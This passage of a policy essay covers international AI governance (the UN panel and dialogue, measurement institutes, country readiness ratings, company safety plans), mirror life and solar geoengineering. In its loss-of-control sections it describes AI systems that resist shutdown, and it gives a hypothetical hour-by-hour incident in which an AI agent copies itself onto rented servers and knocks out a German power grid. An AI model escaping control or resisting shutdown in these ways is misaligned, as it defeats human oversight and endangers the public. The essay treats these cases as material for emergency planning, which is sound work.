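The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue together by consensus in August 2025. The Secretary-General nominates the panel's members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them to serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review research on non-military AI and write a yearly summary that should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly approved the first 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

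This procedure gives governments a reason to accept the panel's findings, but it also lets them influence who writes those findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a fragile balance between scientists' need for freedom from political pressure and governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities. Institutions that fail to meet either need lose their authority.

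The UN scientific panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covers seven areas, including security, the economy and child safety, and describes the same evidence dilemma as the *International AI Safety Report*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads that report and co-chairs the UN panel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. The panel's main advantage is its direct access to every government.

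The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva a few days later, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found little common ground in their statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, didn't mention human rights. The statements also contained very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security. The most common theme was access to the technology.

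Access could matter for catastrophic risk as part of a bargain. Poorer countries could receive testing tools and training in return for reporting incidents, much as the Pandemic Agreement would exchange vaccines for pathogen samples.

The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before a review of UN digital policy that September. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) calls this a more demanding task than the first meeting faced. The first co-chairs reported that states still differed on the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance.

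The consensus of 2025 has already weakened. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. Russia had proposed the draft to support the panel and the dialogue, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Some opponents may have disliked the sponsor or the wording more than the two bodies, but the vote is a bad sign for talks that depend on agreement.

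### The network of institutes

The United States launched the network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among the founding members. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Its members tested AI agents together in 2025, mainly to learn how differences in method affect the results. In February 2026 they published the practices they agree on for automated tests, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose members include companies and research institutes.

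This technical work is useful because two institutes that test the same model in different ways may disagree about whether it is dangerous. It is also the easier kind of joint work, because every member gains from using the same method and no country has to restrain its own companies.

### What stronger bodies would add

Most proposals for stronger international bodies copy existing ones. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) lists the popular models as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the European physics laboratory CERN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He thinks red lines are the most important thing missing, above all against AI that nobody could control or contain. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a system centred on the United Nations to connect existing efforts.

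| Proposal | Gap it would fill | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Climate-style scientific panel | No shared account of the evidence | The UN panel now does this, but companies hold much of the evidence |
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | Nobody can check safety claims across borders | Someone can copy a model without leaving anything missing for inspectors to find |
| Joint laboratory like CERN | Governments depend on companies for expertise | It would be very expensive and could create the same dangers |
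| Treaty on red lines | No agreed limits | States must agree where the lines are and how to detect a breach |
| UN-centred system | Separate efforts don't connect | States disagree about the UN's role |

Uncertainty about where the danger starts may be the worst obstacle to red lines. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. Contributions collapsed when the players didn't know how much was enough, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Governments may face the same problem, because nobody knows exactly how capable an AI system must be before it becomes uncontrollable. A red line on conduct, such as a ban on releasing systems that copy themselves without permission, would be easier to define than one on capability.

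Chesterman also points out that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. At a UN summit in 2024, states committed to making their digital laws comply with human rights law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. A treaty among governments would therefore do little unless each government bound its own companies. The United States and China matter most because they are home to most of the leading developers. States have some power over companies because they can control the supply of advanced chips and access to their markets.

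### Does it take a disaster?

Chesterman is sceptical that states will build much of this in time. He argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the IAEA Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He accepts that states sometimes act quickly, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. But they have struggled to act on climate change despite a fairly clear scientific consensus, and there is no consensus on AI.

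Mengesha argues that AI governance can't rely on learning from failures. Nuclear safety and disease control developed their procedures over decades, partly in this way. AI failures may do more harm and leave less time to respond, so governments and companies would have to build the capacity to coordinate before the failure that would normally prompt them to.

That argument shows why waiting would be dangerous, but states may not act early even when they have good reason to. Crises also have a mixed record of prompting them to act. The IAEA began work in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and by then three countries had nuclear weapons.

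The response to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 was much faster. By September, states had adopted a convention requiring any country whose nuclear accident could affect its neighbours to notify them at once, directly or through the IAEA. The negotiators could build on guidelines for sharing such information that the agency had published the year before.

States may well refuse to give an AI inspectorate real power until something goes badly wrong. They can still draft the rules, choose contact points, and test procedures beforehand, which takes few resources and would save months after a disaster.

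### Rating 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's 2026 report assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. Thirteen have high incomes, eight have upper-middle incomes and three are poorer. The researchers used public evidence available by 31 August 2026 and worked in three stages:

1. They answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether an official channel exists for reporting AI incidents.
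2. They used the answers to put the country in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) down to D, on each of 22 indicators. Each tier has its own required combination of answers, so a country can't reach it by collecting enough minor ones.
3. They grouped the indicators into six dimensions and counted the countries in the top two tiers, S and A, which they describe as having "relatively stable arrangements".

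| Dimension | A stronger result | A weaker result |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Setting standards: about two-thirds | Laws and policies: more than half |
| Technical safety and evaluation | Safety research: nearly half | Control over deployment: about one-fifth |
| Verification and compliance | Independent verification: more than 40% | Incident reporting: about one-quarter |
| Monitoring, warning and response | Spotting risks: about two-thirds | Incident response and recovery: about 40% |
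| Accountability | Rules for AI agents: about one-third | Clear division of responsibility: about one-quarter |
| Coordination and capacity building | Taking part in international bodies: more than half | Sharing warnings and joint exercises: fewer than 30% |

Most of the 24 governments attend international meetings, but few have practised responding to an AI emergency with another country.

The researchers don't publish an overall score or ranking, which is sensible because the indicators aren't equally important. But they publish the rule for each tier, so critics can check the ratings, which wasn't possible with Fisher and Sandberg's plus signs.

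Counting public documents can show that a law or a reporting channel exists, but not how well it would work. For example, a country reaches tier A for joint exercises if it has taken part in one multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024 and has either a sharing agreement or one joint warning with another country. A government that practises every month gets no extra credit. The Global Health Security Index had the same weakness.

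Other features of the method affect the results:

- A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a country with a good but secret emergency plan looks unprepared.
- They chose countries partly because public information was available. Countries that publish little are probably under-represented, so the results may be too favourable as a guide to the rest of the world.
- They count European Union rules separately for France, Germany and Italy. One new EU law can therefore raise a result by up to 3/24, or 12.5 percentage points.
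- To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official record of a specific incident. A country that has had no incidents can't qualify.

The indicators also reward some kinds of regulation regardless of their purpose. One indicator, for example, is whether companies must register AI systems. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that China requires developers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment. The assessment covers whether a model upholds "core socialist values". Chinese rules so far deal mostly with content and ordinary security, so a country can score well on such an indicator without being much better protected against a catastrophe. This is relevant because most of the writing team works at Chinese institutions, although one of the project's three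 leaders is at Cambridge.

China has gone further than many countries in naming AI as a possible cause of emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Non-binding guidelines published that September divide AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and set out what companies should do before, during and after an incident.

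### What company policies leave out

Mengesha finds a *coordination gap* in AI companies' safety policies, including their if-then commitments. The policies focus on preventing harm, and each covers one company's decisions. They barely deal with how that company, its rivals, cloud providers, power companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed.

Even very good prevention fails eventually. If safeguards stop 99% of dangerous failures, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

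*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%*

if the failures are independent.

The policies also treat each danger separately. Mengesha gives the examples of a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory and a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself further. It is unclear which company threshold either event would cross, or who would take charge.

Companies have little reason to prepare better for AI failures. A company that pays for emergency staff or limits its later choices bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague plans also leave a company more room to negotiate with regulators.

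Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry*. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two companies that each expect the other to call the police. Companies with good plans could get easier access to public contracts, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger occurred could lose a deposit.

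The comparison is the most valuable part because no company can find such a gap by checking only its own plan. The weakness is that writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. Regular drills and the deposit would help, though companies would probably resist the deposit. The details would have to stay confidential, since attackers could use them.

Zhang and colleagues would instead start with prevention. They want China to make company safety policies compulsory, and compare these policies to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. Defence in depth requires both prevention and measures that limit harm when prevention fails, but governments and companies have so far put very few of the latter in place for AI.

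### Planning by what a government can do

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst ones. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI because experts disagree so widely about what will happen and when. Britain's security risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an annual chance below 1 in 100,000.

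They would start from the government's abilities instead. A planner doesn't need to know how likely a model is to escape onto rented servers to ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether it could legally order a shutdown. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose scenarios that differ as much as possible. They use four kinds of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats. Within each, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, which gives eight combinations.
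2. List capabilities as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power".
3. For each scenario, judge whether each capability applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. Then rate how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others.
4. Pick priorities with a stated rule. A cautious government might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire.

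The differences between scenarios matter because planning around similar ones prepares a country for only a narrow range of emergencies. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios that American planners once used for national emergencies involved terrorism.

In a small pilot, getting institutions to act and taking joint international action ranked near the top under almost every ranking rule. If this result holds, governments could start on both without first agreeing which danger is most likely. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop the crisis outright. It ranked containing a deployed system first and getting institutions to act near the bottom.

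The pilot also suggested that loss-of-control scenarios are unusually demanding. Some required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all 12 would work is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

These results are very preliminary. The team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a large panel of experts. The method is more convincing than the rankings, and Britain and the United States already use versions of it for other emergencies.

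### Managing a loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what a response might involve when an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher sees no point in a response plan for the impossible cases and recommends making changes beforehand so that control could be regained, even if at great cost. One example is making sure that people can physically shut down a power supply.

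For the rest, the response depends on whether the system is resisting:

| Severity | The system works against its controllers | Control is lost by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Watch it more closely, isolate it, use other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints |
| Class 1 | Shut down networks and cut off computing power, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdowns and separation of national networks |
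| Class 2 | Turn off power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once |

In an accident, a group of trading systems might drain a market faster than people can react. Disconnecting the systems from each other stops this, so automatic *circuit-breakers* like those on stock exchanges work well for such accidents. A system that resists being shut down would adapt to a fixed rule, so officials would have to escalate step by step. They should also remove the threat before reconnecting anything, since hidden copies of it could start again.

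The distinction helps in planning but may be hard to apply in time. Early on, officials might not know whether they were dealing with an accident, a hostile system or a human hacker. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and argues that the response should still work if both are poor. That seems optimistic for the severe measures. Turning off a country's electricity could kill many people who depend on medical equipment, and few leaders would order it without strong evidence.

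Gruetzemacher therefore links response to resilience. Leaders who know that hospitals have backup power and that food supplies can last for weeks are more likely to approve a shutdown when they need one. Those investments would also help in a storm or a war, so they are easier to justify than preparations for AI alone.

### A made-up incident, hour by hour

Suppose that in early 2027 an AI agent copies itself from a Californian developer's computers to rented servers in Singapore, and from there breaks into the control system of a German electricity company. The agent's model is already on sale in Europe.

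| Hour | What happens | Who has to tell whom | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The copy starts running in Singapore | Nobody, because nobody knows | Early detection |
| 8 | The cloud company notices unusual activity and emails the account holder | Probably nobody, since its own services still work | A way to find and warn the developer |
| 12 | 200,000 German homes lose power | The electricity company must warn the German authorities within 24 hours | Any sign that AI is involved |
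| 20 | The developer discovers the copying | California within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; New York within 72 hours; the EU within 5 days | A duty to tell Singapore |
| 30 | German investigators trace the attack to Singapore and ask its cyber emergency team for help | Nobody; the request is voluntary | A shared scale for how serious an AI incident is |
| 36 | The cloud company closes the account, but another copy is running in a third country | Nobody | A body that can coordinate shutdowns |
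| 40 | The developer reads about the power cut and recognises its own model | The EU within 2 days, if the damage to infrastructure is serious and irreversible | A direct line to the German investigators |

Zhang and colleagues describe the rules that set the American deadlines and the EU's limits of two and five days. The EU limits are in a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Cybersecurity law sets the German deadline.

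Even these duties are uncertain. The developer might decide at hour 20 that nobody is in imminent danger, because it doesn't yet know about the power cut. A day-long power cut may not count as irreversible, in which case the two-day limit would not apply and the EU might not hear about the incident until hour 140.

By hour 40, the developer can recognise the copies, the cloud company knows which account paid for one of them, and the German investigators know what damage that copy did. No rule requires them to share this information with one another. If the two-day limit applies, the developer must report to the EU by hour 88. If the number of copies doubled every 12 hours, there would by then be about 50 times as many as at hour 20, when the developer found the problem.

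A responsible developer would probably phone the authorities well before the written deadlines. But it might also stay quiet while its lawyers worked out who was liable, and the deadlines would then determine when it had to report.

The existing international bodies would be little help. The UN panel writes assessments, the next Dialogue would be months away, and the network of institutes compares tests. A US export order like the one of June 2026 could make the developer withdraw its product, but wouldn't affect a copy that the developer no longer controlled. The best existing channel is the routine contact between national cyber emergency teams, many of which belong to a worldwide association called FIRST, but it works only if the third country has a team that responds.

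Governments could close most of these gaps without a powerful new agency. Each could name an office that takes reports of AI emergencies at any hour, and agree to pass on any that might affect another country. The International Health Regulations already require something similar for outbreaks. Cloud companies could have the same duty to report as developers. The World Internet Conference's report also proposes shared reporting forms, specialist contacts in each country and deadlines for replying.

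Ordering a shutdown in another country is much harder, because that country would have to accept a foreign government's evidence within hours. Joint exercises could establish beforehand what evidence each side would accept. In April 2026, the World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise called Polaris II to practise sharing information and moving staff during a disease outbreak. A similar exercise for AI would have to include the developers and cloud companies, since they would see the first signs of a failure and could shut down most of the systems.

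## Do the conditions also fit biotechnology and solar geoengineering?

The last resort against an out-of-control AI system is to shut it down. Nobody could do that to mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism that might keep spreading after it escaped. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Operators could easily shut it down, but stopping suddenly could cause a catastrophe.

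Fisher and Sandberg use a table to show that catastrophic risks are complex adaptive networks. Biotechnology and solar geoengineering would probably fall under "runaway technological disasters" in that table. That row lists all five features as "varies", so the table doesn't show whether their conditions fit either technology.

### How mirror life could cause harm

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Its own parts would fit together normally, but molecules from other organisms would fit them badly.

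In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build such a bacterium, warned that nobody should. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, describe how it could do harm:

1. Bacteria regularly get into the body through the gut, the lungs and small cuts, and mirror bacteria would too.
2. The immune system recognises invaders largely by molecular shape, so it might barely respond. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies.
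3. The bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, and multiply until they killed the host.
4. Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. They could spread like an invasive species.

The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans.

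The second step is the least certain. According to a UK Government research note, the same mismatch might stop mirror bacteria from invading cells or causing disease in other ways, and nobody knows how the two effects balance. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), some researchers think it is too early for alarms and moratoriums because nobody has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous. Scientists could test part of the argument by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making anything that can reproduce. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted in *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), says such tests shouldn't be hard for a laboratory with funding.

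There is still time to put the conditions in place for mirror life. Chemists can make mirror DNA about 1,000 units long, but the smallest genome of any laboratory-made cell that can grow by itself has about 531,000 units. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that the first mirror organism is 10 to 30 years away.

The benefits of building a mirror bacterium are so small that the case against it doesn't require certainty about the danger. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living bacterium. Engineers could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but Adamala and colleagues think somebody could remove that safeguard fairly easily. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), only a few existing antibiotics might work against an infection,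 and protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

### What scientists and funders have done

Scientists had pointed out the danger in the journal *Science* as early as 1992. Ireland reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation still gave $4 million to a team that wanted to build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and European funders also backed related work. Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects, and the scientists behind the 2024 warning don't believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

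The response since then has been mostly meetings and statements:

- In 2025, participants at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar in California signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
- In October 2025, scientists, biosafety officers and congressional staff met in Washington, as Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life*, describe. The same month, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), a think tank, called for an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders.
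- In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define red lines.
- The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the warning, has supported further discussions, including one with immunologists, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

Some funders have gone further by refusing to pay for the work. The most important refusal is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, which bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists whose federally funded work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours, and violators can lose federal research money for up to five years. But companies can still pay for the work themselves, and stopping them would take a new law. The White House must review the policy at least every four years.

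A ban on building the organism also leaves open how close to building it researchers may come. The hardest case is a mirror *ribosome*, the molecular machine that assembles proteins. WHO notes that some scientists regard making one as a red line. Fady would rather nobody made one, but says others want one to make mirror drugs. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a debate in which Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework.

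Adamala and colleagues would also restrict two components, a complete mirror genome and a complete set of mirror proteins. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose five laboratories could build a mirror bacterium, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year. Over 30 years, the chance that at least one does is

*1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ = 14%*

If 20 laboratories could do it, the chance would be 45%. Restricting the components keeps the number of capable laboratories low, so safety depends less on all of them showing restraint.

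### Could DNA screening give a warning?

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do this voluntarily and say they have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. They could still stop less than 80% of dangerous orders, because a buyer who wants to avoid screening can choose a company that doesn't screen.

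The rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA are patchy. A 2024 US framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025, an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. Britain's guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

Screening can also fail when companies do it. In a test reported in 2024, Rey Edison and colleagues at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the DNA. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Many got past the screening software. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

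Screening has a more basic gap for mirror life. The sequence of a mirror genome could be copied from a harmless laboratory strain, so comparing it with known pathogens would not reveal the danger, which comes from the handedness of the molecules. Companies would instead have to flag orders for long mirror DNA or large amounts of its building blocks. Adamala and colleagues recommend considering such a system.

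It would raise false alarms, since one of those building blocks, the mirror image of thymidine, is the hepatitis B drug telbivudine. A threshold based on length would avoid most of these, but companies would need to notice when a customer split a long order between suppliers.

Finding the organism itself would be harder. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists detection among the open technical questions. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported a possible method only in November. Once a detector found mirror bacteria in the wild, it would probably be too late to remove them.

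### Scoring the response to mirror life

In the scores below, "strong" means people already act as the condition requires, "partial" means a working measure has a large gap, and "weak" means only proposals or general-purpose measures exist.

| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Strong | Scientists changed their minds about their own goal, published their doubts and invited counterarguments |
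| Flexibility and speed | Partial | The US can cut off federal funding quickly, but not private work or work abroad |
| Integrated monitoring and action | Weak | No established system tracks mirror components, and ordinary DNA screening would miss them |
| Cooperation and coordination | Partial | Scientists from nine countries gave the warning and several funders refuse to pay, but there is no moratorium |
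| Resilience and preparedness | Weak | Countermeasures might protect a few places or species |

The last score may never improve much. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, treat countermeasures as a limited fallback and put nearly all the effort into prevention. The second and third layers of defence in depth would probably fail, so safety depends on the first layer, prevention.

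They also reject adaptive governance, the approach Fisher and Sandberg find most promising, because there are few reliable warning signs and it might already be too late to act after the first successful experiment. This is a serious objection. London's planners can wait for the sea to rise by a set amount because they will still have decades to respond. A laboratory might announce a mirror ribosome years before anyone built a mirror cell, but it might also work in secret. Governments could still revise the list of restricted components as the science changed, but the ban on building the organism has to come first.

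Kalra and colleagues want the United States to start with China, through open scientific collaboration and shared risk assessments, and to promise never to build mirror life even if it suspects a rival of trying. The July policy makes collaboration harder because it bars federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", and the executive order behind it lists China as an example. Scientists can still meet and share results, but joint experiments on the immune system, which could settle part of the disagreement, would need funding from other sources.

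### Termination shock

The most studied form of solar geoengineering is *stratospheric aerosol injection*. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Volcanoes do the same thing, and the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by up to about 0.5°C for a year or two.

The droplets fall out within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries. Geoengineering would therefore hide warming without removing its cause. If the flights stopped, the hidden warming would return quickly, which scientists call *termination shock*. A simple model is

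*returned warming after t years = M × (1 − e^(−t/10))*

where M is the warming that the droplets were hiding. The 10 is a rough guess at how many years the climate takes to make up most of the difference.

| Hidden warming (M) | Returned in the first decade |
|---|---|
| 0.2°C | 0.13°C |
| 0.5°C | 0.32°C |
| 1°C | 0.63°C |
| 2°C | 1.26°C |

Human activity already warms the planet by about 0.27°C a decade. Stopping a solar geoengineering programme that was offsetting 0.5°C of warming would roughly double that rate for a decade, while stopping one that was offsetting 2°C would multiply it by more than five. Farmers and ecosystems would have much less time to adapt than if the warming had come gradually.

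Flexibility usually includes the power to reverse a decision quickly, but stopping a large solar geoengineering programme quickly would be dangerous. Operators could end it safely only by phasing it out over decades while governments cut emissions or removed carbon dioxide from the air. The programme might have to last longer than the United Nations has existed, through wars, recessions and changes of government.

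Speed matters less for solar geoengineering. Nobody has a fleet of aircraft that could deliver enough sulphur dioxide, so a large programme would take years to start. The droplets that the gas forms last for about a year, so a break of a few months in the programme would do little harm.

This delay also allows time for resilience measures to work. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock is easier to avoid than many people assume, because several countries could keep spare aircraft and take over if one operator stopped. These backups would protect against a strike, an accident or a hostile government, but much less against a shared cause, such as a world war or a severe pandemic that grounded all the fleets. Seth Baum and colleagues called this scenario a "double catastrophe" in 2013, because survivors of the first disaster would also face rapid warming.

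### The country that wants the most cooling

Cutting emissions tends to follow the law of the least ambitious programme, because each country gains by leaving the work to others. Geoengineering could have the opposite problem, because dozens of governments could afford a modest programme. Smith and Wagner estimated in 2018 that one would cost a little over $2 billion a year in its first 15 years.

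Suppose five countries want cooling of 0°C, 0.2°C, 0.4°C, 0.6°C and 1°C. If all five had to agree, there would be no cooling. If any of them may act alone, the country that wants 1°C cools the whole planet by that much, and the others can only protest, retaliate or try to warm it again. The economist Martin Weitzman called such a country a "free driver". Majority voting would settle on 0.4°C, the middle preference, but that limit would hold only if the country that wants 1°C accepted it.

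A decision to use solar geoengineering would affect regional climates as well as the average global temperature. Aerosols released mainly in the northern hemisphere, for instance, could shift tropical rains south and cause drought in the Sahel. In May 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board concluded that these technologies could cool the planet fairly quickly but have a wide range of unintended consequences.

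### Rules written for other purposes

Rhodes and Kemp found many treaties that might apply to solar geoengineering, but none designed for it. The closest is the 1976 convention on environmental modification (ENMOD). Governments negotiated it after the United States tried to use weather as a weapon in Vietnam. It bans only military or hostile uses, and its preamble endorses peaceful uses.

In 2010, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity decided that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place without an adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks. They made an exception for small, controlled studies. The decision is not binding, though some people call it a moratorium. The United States never joined the convention. Customary law also obliges states to avoid serious harm across borders, but Rhodes and Kemp doubt that this obligation would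 deter anyone.

Meanwhile, private and national work has grown:

- Make Sunsets, a small American company, sells "cooling credits" and releases balloons containing sulphur dioxide. Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after a launch there, and the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company in April 2025.
- Stardust, an American-Israeli company, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. It hoped to begin outdoor tests as early as April 2026.
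- Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for 21 projects in May 2025, including five small outdoor experiments. It requires a published environmental assessment before any of them starts.
- Florida banned geoengineering and weather modification in 2025, following Tennessee.

These amounts are far too small to affect the climate. The private money is still a concern, because a company's investors profit only if somebody eventually buys the cooling. A public agency loses much less by cancelling a disappointing project.

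### Ban it or study it?

In 2022, Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement. Governments would promise not to deploy solar geoengineering, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or support it in international bodies. Hundreds of academics have signed a letter in favour. They argue that the risks are poorly understood, that hope of a technical fix weakens the pressure to cut emissions, and that no existing institution could run a solar geoengineering programme fairly for as long as it would need to last.

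Supporters of governed research reply that warming is itself dangerous, and that a government facing deadly heat might use solar geoengineering despite any agreement it had signed. In 2021, the US National Academies recommended spending $100–200 million on research over five years, with public oversight. Research could reveal side effects that rule out solar geoengineering. It could also help countries detect secret use and work out how to phase out a programme already under way.

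The two sides disagree mainly about whether research makes deployment more likely. So far there is little sign that it does. Public opposition led scientists to cancel the outdoor part of the British project SPICE in 2012, and Harvard researchers gave up a planned balloon experiment in 2024. But these were small university projects, and a large industry with investors would be harder to stop.

Termination shock is a strong argument against deployment, because no institution has shown that it could keep a programme going safely for a century. It is a much weaker argument against computer models or experiments with a few grams of dust, because stopping them would harm nobody. A binding moratorium on deployment and commercial sales, with public funding and published results for small studies, would meet most of the concerns on both sides. Critics could fairly reply that governments often loosen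 such limits once researchers and companies depend on the money.

The case for a complete ban is stronger for mirror life than for solar geoengineering. Nobody needs a mirror bacterium, but people might one day need to cool the planet. Small geoengineering tests are also easy to stop, while even a single mirror bacterium might not be.

### Is there still no treaty?

Fisher and Sandberg quote the legal scholar Silja Voeneky, who wrote in 2019 that "no international treaty on existential and global catastrophic risks and scientific research exists". Taken literally, this was true and still is in December 2026, because no treaty is specifically about catastrophic risk from research.

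Treaties do restrict some of this research. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing biological agents for hostile purposes, whatever technology is used. A state that built mirror bacteria as a weapon would violate it, though the convention has no routine inspections to detect this. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits one kind of experiment, nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

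The treaties leave a larger gap for dangerous work with peaceful aims. The weapons convention and ENMOD both permit research for peaceful purposes. A company that built a mirror bacterium to make drugs, or cooled the planet to help farmers, might therefore break neither treaty, even though it could do as much harm as an attack. Newer agreements do little to close the gap. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI largely exempts research and development. The Pandemic Agreement, which asks countries to improve laboratory safety, isn't yet open for signature.

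Voeneky also argued that treaty law is not sufficient to govern these areas of research. The experience with mirror life supports her view, since scientists and funders changed course without any treaty. But voluntary restraint does not stop anyone who chooses not to take part. A short treaty banning the creation of mirror organisms for any purpose would be a good first test of whether states can regulate research based on its possible harm, because almost nobody would have to give up anything they want.

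The conditions that are hardest to meet differ between the two technologies:

| | Mirror life | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest condition | Integrated monitoring and action | Cooperation and coordination |
| Why | Governments must notice and stop the work before the first organism exists, and there may be few signs | Countries must agree on how much to cool the planet, then keep the programme going for decades or longer |
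| Role of resilience | Very limited, because nobody could protect whole ecosystems | Essential, because spare aircraft in several countries could prevent termination shock |
| Role of speed | Vital before the first organism exists, and probably of little use afterwards | Limited, because starting takes years and a short break does little harm |
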